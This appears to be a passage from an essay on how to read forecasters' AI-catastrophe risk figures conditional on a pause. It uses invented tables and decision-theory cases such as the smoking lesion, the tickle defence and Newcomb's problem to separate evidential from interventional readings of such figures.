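The remedies all assume that a forecaster's figure can go wrong in the same way as a hospital's death rate, but the two are different kinds of number. When 103 of 620 treated patients die, the 16.6% death rate is a frequency that anyone with the records can count. Kokotajlo's 15% is a degree of belief, one person's judgment about a future that will happen at most once. A skeptic could say that confounding is a defect of data, that a forecaster has no data set, and that someone asked about a pause may have been thinking about its effects all along.

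### Beliefs about a single future

The skeptic is right that forecasters have a shortcut. Epidemiologists have to work out what a drug does from the risk they observe among people who took it, but a forecaster with views on what makes AI dangerous can estimate the effect of a pause directly. People may even reason this directly about effects by default when the choice is theirs. Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments that support this idea in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. But a forecaster is usually predicting somebody else's choice, and it is natural to wonder why that person made it.

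Confounding can arise without a data set. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. Someone who thinks it does nothing should still expect a stranger with high levels to outlive one with low levels. That belief is sound, and it leads to a mistake only if they start taking supplements because of it.

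A pause-conditional risk figure can be sound in the same way. A forecaster who has no data but accepts the whole alarm model should believe both that the risk is 23.8% given a pause and that it would be 13.8% if governments paused regardless.

A forecaster asked for the second figure, the interventional one, can drift toward the first without noticing, because she is likely to picture how a pause in 2029 came about. If she imagines that it began with an escaped AI, she has added an alarm to the scenario, and if she imagines that it began with a far-sighted president, she has added good government. She should add neither. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, point out that an event fixed from outside is no longer a sign of its normal causes. The LEAP experts seem to have kept to this rule, but Greenblatt's ranking by political will can't.

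A medical decision also depends on a belief about one case. Philip Dawid's *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021) describes most causal inference as "assisted decision making". His example is a person with a headache deciding whether to take two aspirins. She needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if she takes the tablets and one if she doesn't, and both are her own beliefs. She can base them on other people's headaches if she regards those people as exchangeable with her, which roughly means that she would expect the same results if she and they swapped places. If her headache is unusually severe, she has to look for people with equally severe ones. She could also use her own past headaches, which might give a different answer, so Dawid doesn't think there is an "objective" distribution for her to discover.

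A president considering a pause can also compare her beliefs about the risk with and without one, but unlike someone deciding whether to treat a headache, she has no earlier cases to check them against. A forecaster can carefully estimate the risk if a pause were imposed and still be wrong about what a pause does, and no trial will correct that error as trials could correct doctors' beliefs about digoxin. This is a more serious difference from medicine than the lack of a data set that could be confounded.

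Forecasters can check themselves using another of Dawid's distinctions, between the treatment someone is selected for and the treatment they actually get. With this distinction, a researcher can ask about a patient whom the doctor chose to treat but who never got the drug. Forecasters can draw the same distinction in the alarm model.

| | Share of worlds | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
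|---|---|---|---|
| Governments decide to pause | 26% | 23.8% | 39.6% |
| Governments decide not to pause | 74% | 10.3% | 17.2% |
| All worlds | 100% | 13.8% | 23.0% |

The two figures that made a pause look harmful, 23.8% and 17.2%, are the risks when governments do what they decided to do. The other two are the risks when something blocks a pause that governments had decided on, and when something forces a pause on unwilling governments. Within each row, a pause cuts the risk by two fifths, which is its true effect.

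A forecaster can check her figures for this confounding by imagining that governments agree to a pause and a court strikes it down on a technicality the day before it starts. If she gives that world the same risk as one that never considered pausing, she thinks the decision to pause reveals nothing about danger or competence. If the two risks differ, her figures for paused and unpaused worlds partly reflect why governments pause.

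### When the decider has already seen the alarm

People who decide on a pause usually know why they are considering one, which may keep those reasons from misleading them. Philosophers have debated a similar question since around 1980, often using an imaginary case called the smoking lesion.

In this case smoking is harmless. A gene causes lung cancer and separately makes people want to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. Suppose 20% of people have the gene. Of the people with the gene, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of the people without it, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Then 27.5% of smokers and 7.6% of non-smokers get cancer. Someone who would slightly enjoy smoking, and doesn't know whether she has the gene, has to decide whether to smoke.

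Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Smoking doesn't change her genes, so her risk is 14% either way and she may as well smoke if she enjoys it. Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, evaluates an act by what it is evidence for, using the probability of each outcome given the act. It therefore seems to imply that she shouldn't smoke. Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice, because giving up cigarettes wouldn't remove the gene. The philosopher David Lewis called the evidential approach an irrational policy of "managing the news". A president in the alarm model would be following the same policy if she refused to pause because paused worlds have a higher risk.

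Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The gene has to make people smoke somehow, most plausibly through a craving. Suppose that 80% of people with the gene feel the craving, that 20% of the others do too, and that nearly everyone who feels it smokes. A woman who notices the craving can work out that she has a 50% chance of having the gene and a 27.5% chance of cancer. If giving in has nothing else to do with the gene, her risk is the same whether she smokes or not:

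P(cancer | craving, smokes) = P(cancer | craving, doesn't smoke) = 27.5%

The craving "screens off" the act, meaning that once she knows about the craving, she learns nothing more about the gene from the act. Evidential decision theory now implies that she should smoke, as causal decision theory does.

There may be no craving to notice, so Eells generalized the argument. According to *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023), Eells assumed that whatever leads a rational person to act must work through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, she has a "metatickle", and her act gives her no further evidence. Later versions describe a process in which her leaning toward an act is itself evidence, which may change her probabilities and therefore her leaning. She repeats this until there is nothing left to learn.

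A president who leans toward a pause can likewise ask why, and she will find most of the answer in her briefings. In the alarm model, if she knows that alignment is hard, she compares a 50% risk without a pause to a 30% risk with one, and if she knows that it is easy, she compares 5% to 3%. Signing the pause then gives her no new evidence about how hard alignment is, so the two decision theories agree.

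But the defence applies only to the president's own probabilities. The 23.8% and 17.2% in a newspaper would be an outsider's figures, averaged over possibilities that include some she has already ruled out. If she used them in place of her own, she would be as misled as anyone.

### Hidden causes and private evidence

The tickle defence assumes that people know their own reasons, but some don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that Lewis and John Pollock raised this objection, since decision theory should also advise these people. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, argues that even a rational person need not know all her desires, as long as she acts in the way that best satisfies them.

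Governments may know their reasons less well than individuals do, since a decision to pause AI can pass through a cabinet, a legislature and many lobbyists. Much of this doesn't matter to a president deciding whether to sign a pause treaty, because she sees the draft before she decides. If only a competent civil service could have produced a workable treaty, the draft is already evidence of competence, whether or not she signs. But hidden influences on her own choice could still matter. For example, cautious presidents may be more likely to sign and may also handle later crises better. If she doesn't know how cautious she is, signing would be evidence that she is cautious and will handle later crises well, and an evidential decision theorist would have to count that as a reason to sign.

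A cause can also affect what a person does without affecting their reasons. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the smoking case in which the gene affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do. Ahmed replied that the choice is then whether to try to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. The same reply works for pauses, so a president should look at the risk given an attempt to pause rather than the risk given an actual pause.

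Suppose 30% of governments are capable, and all governments are equally likely to attempt a ten-year pause. Capable ones complete it 80% of the time and the others 10%. The risk of catastrophe is 10% under capable governments and 30% under the others, and a pause has no effect on either. The risk given an attempt is 24%, the same as for all governments. The risk given a completed pause is 14.5%, because 77% of the governments that complete one are capable. As in the war games, a president can choose only whether to attempt a pause, so 14.5% isn't the risk of any option she has.

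A different problem arises when the decider has evidence that others lack. Dynomight imagines traders betting on Tesla's share price if the chair of its board fires Elon Musk. A new chief executive would be slightly better, but there are rumors that the chair hates Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. Traders should expect the price to fall if she fires him, since that would suggest that the rumors are true. The chair already knows whether she hates him, so she would learn nothing from firing him. If she doesn't hate him, she could correctly expect the price to rise if she fires him.

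A president who has read a classified report on a failed safety test already knows her reason for ordering a pause, so the decision gives her no further evidence of danger. This argument, known as the tickle defence, doesn't extend to legislators, allies and the public. They haven't seen the report, so the pause is evidence of danger to them.

### What evidential decision theorists say

Evidential decision theorists think that a decider should condition on everything she knows, including why she is considering the act, so they don't recommend using the misleading comparison. They think that once she has conditioned on all of this, she usually doesn't need to mention causes. Jeffrey valued the theory partly because it is simpler. Ahmed also defends it and thinks that most of the supposedly realistic counterexamples fail.

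Evidential decision theorists also have an answer to the charge of managing the news, based on Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you also to take an open box containing $1,000. In Huttegger's version, the predictor has a 90% chance of being right, so the evidential calculation values taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Causal decision theorists take both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed. Evidential decision theorists take one and point out that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the game rewards irrationality. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news, but don't think Newcomb's problem shows this,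 because other decision theories also recommend taking one box.

Huttegger finds that evidential and causal decision theory agree more widely than philosophers had thought, and conflict only when a decision-maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent. One remaining conflict, the "twin" prisoner's dilemma, could matter for a pause. In it, two isolated people think so alike that each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's, though neither can influence the other. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, and causal decision theory recommends defecting. If American and Chinese leaders reasoned that much alike, an evidential decision theorist could count a unilateral American pause as evidence that China was pausing too. But China would probably notice an American pause and react to it, which both theories take into account. The theories disagree only about whether to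 count the evidence that would remain if neither government could see the other, and that evidence is probably weak because the two governments differ so much.

So a president doesn't have to settle this debate before using a forecast. She needs figures conditional on what she knows, and in her case these will be close to the interventional figures.

### Which pause?

A comparison of two drugs at stated doses is fairly precise, but "a pause" could mean a two-week halt at one company, a ten-year treaty or a shutdown of every large data center. Even a forecaster who intends to estimate the effect of imposing a pause may not have said what kind of pause.

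Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem with obesity. Miguel Hernán, who led the reanalysis of the nurses' records, and S. L. Taubman objected in 2008 to estimates of how many deaths obesity causes, because people can reach the same weight through diet, exercise or surgery, and these may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes them as calling the outcome of being "assigned to" a certain body mass index "too vague a concept". If so, any causal comparison that uses that outcome is also vague.

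*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* describes a similar problem with breastfeeding. Some mothers who start breastfeeding stop before three months, and some also use formula. Starting breastfeeding could therefore affect a baby's weight differently when somebody imposes it than when mothers choose it.

Vagueness can make two forecasters who agree appear to disagree. In this invented example, both put the risk at 23% if nobody pauses, and they agree about what each kind of pause would do.

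| Kind of pause | Risk if it is imposed | How often forecaster A has it in mind | How often forecaster B has it in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops for two weeks | 23% | 80% | 10% |
| Ten-year treaty with inspections | 13% | 15% | 60% |
| Shutdown of all large data centers | 18% | 5% | 30% |
| Risk given "a pause" | | 21.3% | 15.5% |

Forecaster A seems to think that pauses barely help, and Forecaster B that they cut the risk by a third. Neither 21.3% nor 15.5% is the risk that would result from any action a government could take. The confounders may also affect which kind of pause happens, so a figure for pauses in general could confuse the effects of different pauses with the reasons for them.

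Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, gives the best defence of the vaguer question. He thinks the effect of obesity is perfectly well defined, because do(obesity) stands for an ideal, minimal change to the body that leaves everything else alone, however hard that change would be to make. Similarly, nobody can change the pressure in a tire without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of air, but it still makes sense to ask how tire pressure affects the ride. He also argues that such knowledge is useful. If we knew that smoking had no effect on cancer, we would also know that cigarette taxes couldn't prevent cancer, without studying the taxes.

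By analogy, one could define the risk if the most capable AI systems stayed at their 2029 level for five years, whatever held them there. The LEAP question about slow progress is close to this. If five more years wouldn't reduce the risk at all, no treaty that only delayed progress would be worthwhile. If they would halve it, a president would still need to know the effect of the treaty itself, because the method of pausing also brings inspections, secret projects and a growing stock of chips. Pearl also accepts that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", has a range of effects unless one adds further assumptions. "Pause AI" is such an action, and in the example its effect ranges from nothing to a cut of ten percentage points.

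No description can cover every detail, even in drug research. The old boxed warning on hormone therapy was wrong partly because it applied results for one set of drugs to others. A sensible standard is to keep adding detail until the remaining differences between versions of a treatment would hardly change the answer. The target trial for a pause specifies most of that detail, including who has to stop, but not what happens to chip production during the pause. The phrase "if AI is paused" doesn't come close to this standard, but Plan A does because a long document describes it.

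Medical studies usually assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Dawid notes that vaccination breaks this assumption, because vaccinated people protect others. A pause by one company breaks it too, since its rivals may catch up, copy it or hire its staff, and any catastrophe would affect all of them. The effect of one company's pause therefore depends on what the others are doing, so the forecaster has to state that as well as who has to stop.

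### Who needs which figure

An outside forecaster, or an insurer covering a company's liability for AI accidents, can't influence whether a pause happens. Both should use the evidential figure, and the reason for the pause too if they learn it. But an insurer that offers cheaper cover to companies that pause would cause some pauses, so it needs to know how a pause changes the risk, as well as how risky the companies that pause are.

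The interventional figure legislators need depends on what they are voting on. Suppose a government that knows how hard alignment is asks legislators who don't know to approve a pause. They can infer from the request that alignment is probably hard, so they should compare a risk of 23.8% if they approve with 39.6% if they refuse, as in the first row of the table of decisions. If they instead took the risk of refusing to be 17.2%, the risk in worlds whose governments never asked, approval would look like a mistake.

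A standing law is different because it applies however the world turns out. In the alarm model, a law that required a pause whenever alignment proved hard, but not otherwise, would lead to a risk of 15%. Pausing in every world would reduce the risk only slightly more, to 13.8%. Both figures should be compared with 18.9%, the risk if governments keep deciding for themselves, since some of them would pause without a law. The 15% figure assumes that hard alignment can be detected, which would be difficult if the danger were hidden.

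Advocates need to be the most careful with these figures. Anyone who quotes "15% with Plan A" as a reason to adopt the plan is relying on the interventional reading, and so are opponents who quote a high risk given a pause as evidence that pausing doesn't work. If advocates can contact the forecaster, they should ask whether the number would change if the pause came about by accident. Otherwise it is safer to present the figure as what the forecaster expects in worlds that reach such a deal.

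| Feature of the medical comparison | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for treatment can distort the figure | Yes | A forecaster's beliefs about paused worlds can include beliefs about why they paused |
| Adjusting for the kind of case | Yes | The formula is the same, with judgments in place of patient counts |
| Those who choose the treatment know more than those who study it | Yes | Governments and companies have private evidence, as digoxin's prescribers did |
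| The treatment is defined | In part | A written plan can be specific, but "a pause" covers many actions |
| One patient's treatment doesn't affect other patients | In part | A pause by one company changes what its rivals do, but a worldwide pause has no outsiders |
| There are many similar cases to compare | No | Nobody has records of worlds that did and didn't pause |
| Trials can correct a mistaken belief | No | Nobody can randomize a worldwide pause |
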